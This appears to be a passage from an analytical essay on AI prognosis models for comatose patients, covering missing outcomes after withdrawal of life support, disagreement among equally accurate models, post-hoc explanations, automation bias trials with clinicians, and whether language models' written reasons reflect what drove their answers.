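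However, a trial would have to be enormous to detect rare errors. The model in the first example reduced recoveries from 200 to 190 in every 1,000 patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. TTM2 had 1,861 patients in total. A trial of that size might show that a model was disastrous, but it could easily miss one that led to the deaths of one in 20 patients who could have recovered.

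The trial would also compare the model with usual care, in which doctors make hidden mistakes of their own. If equal numbers of patients recovered with and without the model, the hospital could conclude that the model had probably not made matters much worse, but not how many patients in both groups could have woken. To find out, the trial would have to keep patients in both groups on treatment for longer, at least where their families agreed.

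A hospital could make the model's errors easier to see by using forecasts of recovery only as a reason to continue treatment and ignoring forecasts of death. If a forecast of recovery was wrong, the patient would stay on life support and not wake, and doctors could count these cases. Some of these patients would go through weeks of treatment that did them no good, but no one would die because doctors acted on a forecast of death.

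## Equally accurate models that disagree about the same patient

Developers who train a model to predict recovery from coma have to decide how to count patients who died after doctors withdrew life support. Suppose 100 patients have the same test results. Doctors continue treating 20 of them, of whom two recover, and withdraw life support from the other 80. If the developer leaves out the 80, the model will predict a 10% chance of recovery for such patients (2 of 20). If she counts the 80 deaths as poor outcomes, it will predict 2% (2 of 100). If she uses an expert estimate that 5% of the 80 would have recovered, it will predict 6% (6 of 100). The true recovery rate if doctors had continued treating all 100 could be anywhere from 2% to 82%, and data from ten times as many patients treated the same way would not narrow that range.

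*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the general reason. Let *o* be everything the hospital recorded, with distribution *p(o)*, and let *z* be a fact it could not observe, such as whether a patient would have woken. A developer adds an assumption *q(z | o)* about how the hidden fact depends on the records, giving the joint distribution *p(o)q(z | o)*. Summing this over all values of *z* gives *p(o)* again, whatever the assumption. Two developers with opposite assumptions therefore expect the same records, so collecting more records cannot show which developer is right.

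### Label indeterminacy

Schoeffer and colleagues use the term *label indeterminacy* when some true labels (the outcomes a model learns from) cannot be known and there is no principled way to choose among estimates of them. An unread scan does not qualify, because a radiologist could still read it.

The definition has two parts because an unknowable past would not matter by itself. A developer can make good forecasts for future patients without knowing whether a particular man would have woken in 2015, as long as her estimates for patients like him are good enough. But every way of making these estimates depends on assumptions that nobody can verify or that people already know to be false.

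### Ten ways to handle the missing outcomes

Schoeffer and colleagues tested how much the choice matters, using 2,676 patients from one American hospital. They knew the outcomes of 1,026. Doctors had withdrawn life support from the other 1,650 (61.7%), and for 1,428 of these the researchers had three ratings each from the expert panel described earlier. They trained ten versions of a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The versions differed only in how they handled the patients whose life support had been withdrawn:

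- *Leave them out.* One version learned only from known outcomes, which would be unbiased only if doctors withdrew life support at random. Another gave extra weight to patients with known outcomes who resembled the missing ones, so a patient with a one-in-five chance of staying on treatment counted five times. This assumes that every kind of patient sometimes stays on treatment and that the records contain everything that influenced the decision. Neither was true here. Some patients had such clear signs of brain damage that doctors practically never continued, and what families told the doctors was not in the data.
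- *Fill in the outcomes from hospital records.* One version counted every withdrawal as a poor outcome. This is very common in medical research, but it assumes that the doctors were always right, which is an odd assumption for a model meant to improve on their decisions. Another version gave each patient the outcome of the most similar patient who had stayed on treatment. It assumes that a similar enough patient exists and that the developer knows which similarities matter.
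- *Use all the expert ratings.* One version used each of the three ratings separately, with a third of the usual weight. One used their average, which may represent nobody's view if the experts see the illness in fundamentally different ways. One used the highest rating, which assumes that the most optimistic expert is right.
- *Use the ratings only where the experts agree.* One version kept patients for whom all three ratings fell on the same side of a 1% chance of recovery. Another kept only those whom all three experts put at 1% or less, and a third added the extra weighting to this. All of them assume that experts who agree are right.

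Each of these choices has a sensible argument behind it, and a developer could defend any of them in a published paper.

### The same accuracy and very different forecasts

The researchers first tested each of the ten versions on patients with known outcomes who were not in that version's training data. They then compared the ten versions' forecasts for the patients whose life support had been withdrawn.

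| Treatment of the missing outcomes | AUC on known outcomes | Share of withdrawn patients given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Left out, with extra weighting | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| All counted as poor | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied from the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Each expert rating used separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Average rating | 0.927 | 6.9% |
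| Highest rating | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Ratings where experts agreed | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Ratings where all experts saw 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with extra weighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The AUCs are practically the same. The largest gap between two versions is 0.006, and each version's AUC varied by more than that from one test group to the next. But if a hospital considered withdrawal for everyone at or below 1%, that would include about 858 of the 1,650 patients with one version and about 10 with another.

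Part of this spread comes from how the researchers recorded the experts' ratings, a detail few doctors would think to ask about. The experts chose from ranges, and the researchers entered each range as its upper end, so "above 1% and up to 5%" became 5%. If two experts saw no chance of recovery and a third chose that range, the average was 1.7%, so the third expert's rating alone put the patient above the 1% line. This helps explain why the versions that used all the ratings put so few patients at 1% or less.

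For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one version gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less and at least one other gave more than 10%. Some gaps were much wider, as with PUH-2015-150, a patient in the paper who died after doctors withdrew life support. The version trained on the highest expert rating gave this patient a chance of recovery of over 70%, while the version that copied outcomes from similar patients gave less than 5%. Both used the same facts about the patient, so they cannot both be right about people with those facts. A family might well continue treatment after hearing the first figure and stop after hearing the second. For the paper's other example patient, the copying version was optimistic and the highest-rating version was not, so a cautious hospital could not simply pick one that is always more optimistic.

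In the paper, all ten versions of the model had an AUC of about 0.92 on patients whose outcomes were known, far above the 0.5 of random predictions. The choice among the versions was arbitrary, and it greatly changed the forecasts for patients whose outcomes were unknown, though it barely affected how the other patients were ranked. The predictions were therefore not "completely random", as Schoeffer calls them in a university interview, *Don't count on AI for advice* (Bruil, 2025).

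### Why recalibration cannot repair the disagreement

When a model's probabilities are too high or too low, developers can often recalibrate them. If only 5% of the patients given a 20% chance of recovery recover, developers change the 20% to 5%. This requires comparing the forecasts with known outcomes, and the outcomes for the 1,650 patients are unknown.

Even with the right outcomes, ordinary recalibration would not make the versions agree, because it can raise or lower patients' forecasts but keeps the patients in the same order. One version left out the missing outcomes, and another copied them from similar patients. The leave-out version gave 76 patients a chance of 1% or less when the copying version gave them more than 10%. For another 25 patients, it was the other way round. The leave-out version therefore ranks all of the 25 above all of the 76, and the copying version ranks them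 all below.

Across the ten versions, 74 patients were in the bottom third of one version's ranking and the top third of another's. So the versions disagree about who is most likely to recover as well as how likely recovery is.

### Models also disagree when outcomes are known

Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, even when no outcomes are missing from the data, a problem researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, studied one cause, the random numbers developers use to train a neural network. They retrained several models 100 times each, using simulated patients and a dataset on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. The neural networks were about as accurate overall as logistic regression, a much simpler method, but their predictions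 for individuals varied more. Changing only the random numbers could shift a network's predictions about as much as training it on a different sample of patients.

One of Miller and Blume's measures is the *decision flip rate*, the share of pairs of retrained models that put a patient on opposite sides of a cut-off. If 80 of 100 retrained networks put a woman above the cut-off and 20 put her below it, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a flip rate of about 32%. A validation report on any one of those networks would not show this disagreement. Miller and Blume recommend measuring it routinely and preferring the more stable model when accuracy is similar.

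Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found the same problem in medical images. They trained groups of 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Almost all the networks in a group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for a group reading blood cells, to 50%, for a group trained on only 546 breast ultrasound images.

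This disagreement can help identify uncertain cases. Lockfisch and colleagues combined up to ten networks, accepted a prediction only when all of them agreed, and left the other cases to a doctor. The accepted predictions were generally more accurate and more stable. But on some chest X-rays all the networks gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their predictions could not reveal the error.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models predicting whether prisoners will reoffend can disagree much less than the theoretical worst case suggests. To settle the remaining disagreements, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. The equivalent for coma would be to use the most hopeful of the ten forecasts. But the version trained on the highest expert rating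 gave only about ten of the 1,650 patients a forecast of 1% or less, so under this policy at most those ten could receive a forecast that low. The policy would prevent many false predictions of poor outcome but give almost no family a clear answer.

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) offers the best defence of using such models anyway. The researchers trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the statistical method, the definitions, the hospital and the training sample, and tested them all on the same 100 patients. The models had an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. Even with training samples of 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. At a cut-off of 10% risk, about 11% of these models disagreed with the majority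 about a typical patient, hardly fewer than the 12% with training samples of 400.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that doctors are still justified in using one of these models if decisions based on it help patients on average, even though another equally useful model would have led to different treatment for some of them. This is a good argument for the Validation View. A woman who needs a decision about surgery is better off with one of several good models than with none, provided her doctor tells her how uncertain the estimate is.

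All the women in the ovarian tumour study had surgery, after which doctors could establish whether the tumour was malignant. Researchers could therefore check that a model was useful on average before accepting that it was arbitrary for some individuals. They cannot make that check for coma patients whose life support was withdrawn. Schoeffer and colleagues also found that the ten versions of their model disagreed more about these patients than about those with known outcomes, so ordinary multiplicity probably does not explain all of the disagreement.

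### Scoring known and unknown outcomes separately

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a model two sets of scores instead of one. The study included 2,497 patients from the same registry from which Elmer and colleagues had selected 2,391 for their expert review. The patients in both papers overlap with those in the ten-version study, but each team selected patients differently, so the percentages should not be combined.

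Shen and colleagues call 1,068 of their patients certain cases because their outcomes were known. Of these, 726 recovered and 342 did not. The other 1,429 are uncertain cases and, as in the expert review, include patients who died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. For the certain cases, the researchers compare forecasts with what happened. For the uncertain cases, they measure how far each forecast is from the average of the experts' estimates, which they treat as informed guesses rather than the truth.

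They then trained a neural network to reduce a combined error:

total error = error on certain cases + λ × squared distance from the experts' estimates on uncertain cases.

When λ is zero, the experts' forecasts have no effect on the network, and a larger λ pulls the network's forecasts closer to the experts'. A second setting gives extra weight to known poor outcomes. The researchers tried 42 combinations of the two settings. The *Brier score* in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with recovery counted as 1 and no recovery as 0, so lower is better.

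| Network | AUC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Average distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the experts | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41.0 points |
| Moderate pull towards them | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
| Strong pull towards them | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The AUC again does not distinguish the models. The network that did not use the experts' estimates gave good probabilities for the certain cases. For the uncertain cases, its forecasts differed from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average, usually because it predicted much better outcomes. Pulling the forecasts towards the experts' estimates reduced this gap but made the probabilities for the certain cases worse.

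Since 68% of the certain cases recovered, giving every one of them a 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of 0.218. Both networks that followed the experts scored worse than that, even though they still ranked patients well. They had learned to give low chances generally, including to many patients who recovered.

Agreement with the experts is also an imperfect goal. Shen and colleagues repeated the earlier study's ten approaches with random forests and another tree-based method, and eight of them with a third kind of model. In all three, counting every uncertain case as a poor outcome came closest to the experts' estimates, even though this approach does not use their ratings. With the second tree-based method, for example, the average distance from the estimates was 14.0 points, compared with 16.4 for a model trained on the average ratings. Most of the ratings were close to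 zero, so a very pessimistic model will be close to them on average. It will be furthest off for the patients in whom the experts saw some hope, whom a hospital would most want to identify. In 225 of the uncertain cases, every expert put the chance of recovery above 1%, and the strong pull lowered the forecasts for this group too.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is calibration, whereas Schoeffer and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of patients changes. These findings are compatible because the stable AUCs describe the ranking of patients with known outcomes, while the changes Schoeffer and colleagues counted were among patients whose outcomes are unknown. A hospital has no outcomes it could use to fix either problem, so it has to decide how much weight to give known results and how much to give expert opinion. Shen and colleagues make that choice explicit but do not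 claim that it has a correct answer.

### What validation and explanation leave out

Suppose a hospital accepts any coma model with an AUC above 0.9 on patients with known outcomes. All ten versions would pass, including the one that gave patient PUH-2015-150 less than 5% and the one that gave the same patient more than 70%. If passing this test counts as proper validation, then under the Validation View a doctor is justified in using whichever figure comes from the version her hospital bought.

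A defender of the Validation View should say that it does not count. London's reply about the pneumonia network applies here too. These tests support using the model only for patients like those tested, and patients whose doctors are considering withdrawal are often different. Testing the ten versions on Korean patients who stayed on treatment might show which is best. This reply saves the Validation View, but it also means that none of the ten has yet passed the test that matters for withdrawing life support.

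An explanation would not reveal the problem either. Suppose one version of the model gives a man a low chance of recovery, and a second program correctly identifies the reasons as his lack of motor response and badly suppressed EEG. His doctor would probably find this convincing, since doctors withdraw life support for the same reasons. But she would not learn from it that this version had learned to treat every withdrawal of life support as a failure to recover, or that an equally accurate version gave him a good chance.

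A study of bail decisions shows that the way developers fill in missing outcomes can change a model's explanations. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court. Defendants held in jail nearly always appear because guards bring them, so nobody knows whether they would have come by themselves. The researchers filled in or left out these outcomes in five ways, and this often changed the predictions more than switching to a different type of model. When they listed the 15 most important features for each version, only nine features were on all five lists, and another twelve were on three or fewer. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025), they had already found that how labels are constructed affects predictions about cases at the European Court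 of Human Rights.

Explanations can also conflict when all the outcomes are known. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, reports that explanations of these models often differ on how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that combining several models made their explanations more alike. But if the models all learned from the same wrong labels, their explanations could agree and still mislead the doctor.

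A doctor would learn more if the developers explained how they obtained the labels. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers report which method they used, why they chose it, what it assumes, whether anyone has verified those assumptions, and any arbitrary choices, such as recording a range as its upper end. They also want developers who tried several methods to publish all the results. The doctor could then see that her patient's forecast depends on a guess about people who died. This information is neither a test result nor an explanation of why the model produced a particular output, so a hospital that strictly followed either view might never ask for it.

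### Doctors learn from the same missing outcomes

The best defense of the models is that doctors have the same problem, since they also learned to forecast without the missing outcomes. Whether a family hears a hopeful forecast may depend as much on which doctor is on duty as on which software the hospital bought. Estimates from the experts whom Elmer and colleagues recruited varied in ways that look just as arbitrary as the models'. One expert gave a lower chance than the panel's median in nine of the 12 cases he or she reviewed, and another gave a higher one in 20 of 26. Experts who worked at the hospital that had treated the patients were more pessimistic than those from elsewhere. In 271 of the 1,431 uncertain cases (18.9%), the experts' ratings were at least three steps apart on the seven-step scale, for example "no chance" and a chance of 5% to 10%. The ten versions differed by a comparable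 amount for 19.6% of patients in a different group.

This is a strong answer to anyone who would reject the models and trust a doctor's impression instead. It does not show that a model's forecast is good enough to justify withdrawing life support, because two sources with the same gap in their evidence can both be unreliable. The gap is also smaller for some human forecasts than for others. Researchers have tested the European rule in Korea, where doctors rarely withdraw life support, but nobody has tested the ten versions there.

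Disagreements between doctors are also easier to discover. If three experts disagree about a patient, the family can hear all three opinions and learn that the prognosis is uncertain. A hospital that installs one of the ten versions applies the same guess about the missing outcomes to every patient, and running the software again produces the same number.

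## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Software that gives the same number every time leaves a doctor with little to question, so many developers add a post-hoc explanation to each forecast. Philosophers who want doctors to have reasons expect several benefits from this, the most practical being that a doctor who can see what drove a forecast might notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians incorrect outputs with and without explanations.

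### How a heat map is made

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Most heat maps rely on *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change if one value in the input or inside the network changed slightly. Developers already use gradients to adjust the weights during training, so calculating them for a finished network takes little extra work.

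*Detecting Pneumonia from Chest X-Rays*, an online tutorial, compares two popular methods. One of them, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains a set of coarse grids. Each grid records where in the X-ray the network found one of its learned patterns. The software then takes these steps:

1. It calculates how strongly the score for pneumonia depends on each grid.
2. It multiplies each grid by that number and adds the grids together.
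3. It keeps the positive values, which raised the score, and lays them over the X-ray as colours.

The other method, integrated gradients, scores each pixel separately. The software gradually turns a blank image into the real X-ray and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. The result is more detailed than a Grad-CAM map but more scattered.

A heat map of an EEG would colour the stretches that pushed the forecast up or down. Such maps are harder to produce well. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) cites two reviews that stress how difficult it is to apply standard explanation methods to signals that change over time.

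### How Shapley values divide up a forecast

When a model uses separate facts, such as an EEG result and a pupil test, developers can give each fact a share of the forecast. The usual method, SHAP, borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs join one at a time, and each input's share is the average difference it makes over every possible order of joining:

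φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input *i*, *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set *S*, and *v(S)* is the model's average forecast given only the inputs in *S*. The sum covers every set *S* that excludes *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

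Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance of recovery for patients on average. For one man, it predicts 10% from his EEG alone, 30% from his pupil reactions alone, and 5% from both together.

| Order | Change from the EEG | Change from the pupils |
|---|---|---|
| EEG first | 40% to 10%: −30 points | 10% to 5%: −5 points |
| Pupils first | 30% to 5%: −25 points | 40% to 30%: −10 points |
| Average | −27.5 points | −7.5 points |

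The two contributions add up to −35 points, the difference between the average forecast and his. With 30 inputs there would be more than a billion sets, so the software usually estimates the contributions from a sample.

The doctor now knows that the EEG mattered more to this model than the pupils did, but not whether the 5% forecast is right, which feature of the EEG lowered it, or what caused that feature.

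The numbers are also easy to misread. The 10% forecast from the EEG alone is an average over patients with his EEG, including those whose pupils react and those whose pupils do not. If the two groups are the same size, the model must give 15% to those with reactive pupils, because it gives 5% to the others. If the man's pupils began to react, his forecast would therefore rise from 5% to 15%, which is ten points rather than the 7.5 she might expect.

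The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the developers compared him only with patients who were still comatose on the third day, and that group's average forecast was 15%, his forecast would still be 5%, but the contributions would add up to −10 points instead of −35.

### The case against post-hoc explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make AI more transparent or less biased for a doctor deciding about an individual patient. They want developers to validate their models rigorously instead, and they warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

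One of their objections concerns what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map of a lung scan shows which areas influenced the network's output, but the doctor has to guess which features of those areas did. People tend to look for confirmation of what they already think, so she will probably assume the network responded to whatever she finds suspicious there. If a heat map highlighted a flat stretch of EEG, she would see suppressed brain activity, although the network might have responded to the trace of a loose electrode. Holm thinks adding text that names the feature would narrow the gap.

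Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates the same problem with two heat maps of one photograph of a dog. One is supposed to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, yet they look almost the same. Developers often publish only the heat map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label would have looked just as convincing.

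Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. She gives the example of a program that predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. In the American data, both are correlated with race. A second program, built to explain the first, could therefore reproduce most of its predictions from race and wrongly suggest that the first program used race.

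The same thing could happen in a coma unit. A second program might reproduce an EEG network's forecasts using how long each patient's heart had stopped, although the network never received that information. If a doctor then learned that the recorded duration was wrong, she would discount a forecast that had not depended on it.

An account can be incomplete without being false, so "must be wrong" is too strong. The Shapley values in the example correctly describe the model's average forecasts and mislead only a doctor who takes them for something else. Rudin suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that name fits them well.

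Harvard Catalyst describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease. The maps may have misrepresented what the networks relied on, or the networks may have relied on the wrong parts of the image, and a doctor who sees a misplaced patch of colour cannot tell which.

### The defence: useful without being exact

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that such explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that scientists often learn from idealised models that are literally false. Holm's version of this argument uses the ideal gas law as an example. Hatherley and colleagues judge an approximation by whether people can use it. In one experiment they cite, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change if its inputs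 changed. They think a doctor with this ability can better judge how much weight to give an output.

The comparison is good, but it sets a high standard. Physicists know that the ideal gas law works well at low pressure and badly near the point where a gas turns liquid, but nobody has established when a heat map of a coma network is reliable. Holm himself says the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models.

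Hatherley and colleagues add that people's stated reasons often differ from their real ones but can still be good reasons. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal because she fears for her position but says there is no money. The lack of money may justify the decision, but it is a poor guide to what she will do next, because she would still say no if the money turned up. Similarly, an AI's explanation for a poor forecast might be absent pupil reactions, which are a medically sound reason for pessimism. If the reactions returned and the forecast stayed the same, the doctor would have been watching a sign that the forecast did not depend on.

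The strongest evidence offered for explanations is a 2024 study of radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. Adding heat maps to the AI's output made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, a benefit that critics doubt explanations provide. The benefit may depend on the task, though, because a radiologist can check a highlighted spot for a lesion, but even an expert cannot tell from a highlighted stretch of EEG whether the patient will wake.

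### Clinicians and deliberately biased AI

The best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians catch errors had a less encouraging result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it.

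Clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the researchers used deliberately biased models. One of these gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

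Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models caused substantial harm, and the heat maps did little to prevent it. With a biased model, the maps had an estimated benefit of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave a substantial part of the harm.

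Accuracy fell further without the heat maps, so this trial gives no evidence that they made errors harder to detect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) nonetheless mentions the 9.1-point fall while arguing that explanations can have that effect.

Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A bright patch over the spine is a warning only to someone who knows that the colours mark the areas the model used, and then asks why a model would use the spine to detect pneumonia.

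### How far wrong advice misleads doctors

Automation bias is strong even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

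| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a real system, and a real product that was wrong about 30% of mammograms would probably not stay in use. But a lower error rate might make doctors less watchful, because they would have fewer chances to learn that the system can fail.

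Teaching doctors about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the patients, but only for half of the physicians.

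About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. Only three of the flawed recommendations contained errors, so if scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

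### When language models write out their reasons

A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which avoids some of the guesswork of a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others each saw one kind of output from GPT-4, by then an old model: a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

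Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the comparison is with radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, those radiologists agreed with it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 30.4% for those who saw the reasoning. But radiologists who saw a plain diagnosis agreed with a wrong one about as rarely, in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was accurate.

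Part of the gain probably came from better advice. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning, it diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly instead of 15, which could account for up to five percentage points. The reasoning still showed a benefit in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom the output was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

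A smaller study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had a similar result. Physicians saw a language model's answer first and its reasoning afterwards. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the harm from biased answers, although the estimates are very imprecise.

Some systems also cite sources, so that doctors can check an answer against a guideline or textbook. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

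Whether they changed their minds was closely related to what they thought of the sources:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had been right gave up their own answer. This does not prove that the sources misled them, because the study did not assign supportive sources at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The study also had no group that saw the answers without sources, so it cannot separate the effect of the sources from that of the answers.

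It was reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the sources. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supportive source, and on 65.8% of the others. But because a supportive source usually accompanies a right answer, it will also persuade sensible people in the few cases where the answer is wrong. That risk may be acceptable when choosing between two skin treatments, but a doctor deciding about life support would need another way to catch those errors.

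### More trust, higher accuracy and caught errors

Studies of explanations often measure different outcomes, and a good result on one is easily mistaken for a good result on another. Many measure whether clinicians trust or like a system more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heat maps high ratings for trust and understandability. But people can trust an explanation that contains no information. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as genuine ones.

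Other studies measure average accuracy. In an experiment from the same review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

Average accuracy can rise even if people get no better at spotting errors. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6% of the time. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

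If these rates held for 1,000 decisions and the advice was right in 900 of them, people shown explanations would follow correct advice about 671 times instead of 629, and override wrong advice 38 times instead of 40. Their correct decisions would rise from about 669 to 709, a gain of four percentage points. A hospital that looked only at the total might conclude that explanations help its doctors catch errors, although the doctors would have caught no more than before. If the wrong advice consisted of false predictions of poor outcome, the explanations would not have helped the patients most at risk from those errors.

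Explanations may not help clinicians catch errors, likely because they make all advice more persuasive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in experiments, almost every type of explanation affected how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, but did not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. The effect depends on the user. In experiments on skin disease, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. This is a reason to be cautious about showing a model's explanation directly to a patient's family, who have even less to check it against than clinicians do.

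Some of the evidence is positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust was well matched to the AI's competence, and good explanations were one of the reasons. In three of those 11, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when they were short of time or found an explanation very reassuring.

### Whether written reasons match what drove the answer

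A written reason helps a doctor check a model's answer only if it contributed to that answer. Language models generate text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it, so reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have contributed to it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can affect the answer, but the model may also have used something it did not mention.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason drove its prediction by changing the input. Suppose a model predicts that a woman will not wake, and its explanation gives absent pupil reactions as the main reason. They could change her record to show that her pupils react, then run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the pupils were probably not the main reason. They could also change something missing from the explanation, such as her age or the name of the hospital, and see whether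 the prediction changes.

None of the trials with doctors described above included such a test. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that language models' explanations can be unfaithful to their decisions, and that such explanations help little in checking the reasoning. Their own trial hints at this too. GPT-4 gave some correct diagnoses with incorrect explanations, so it reached those answers either by luck or by something other than the stated reasoning. The radiologists hardly seem to have noticed the incorrect explanations. They agreed with correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right, although the two figures come from different patients.

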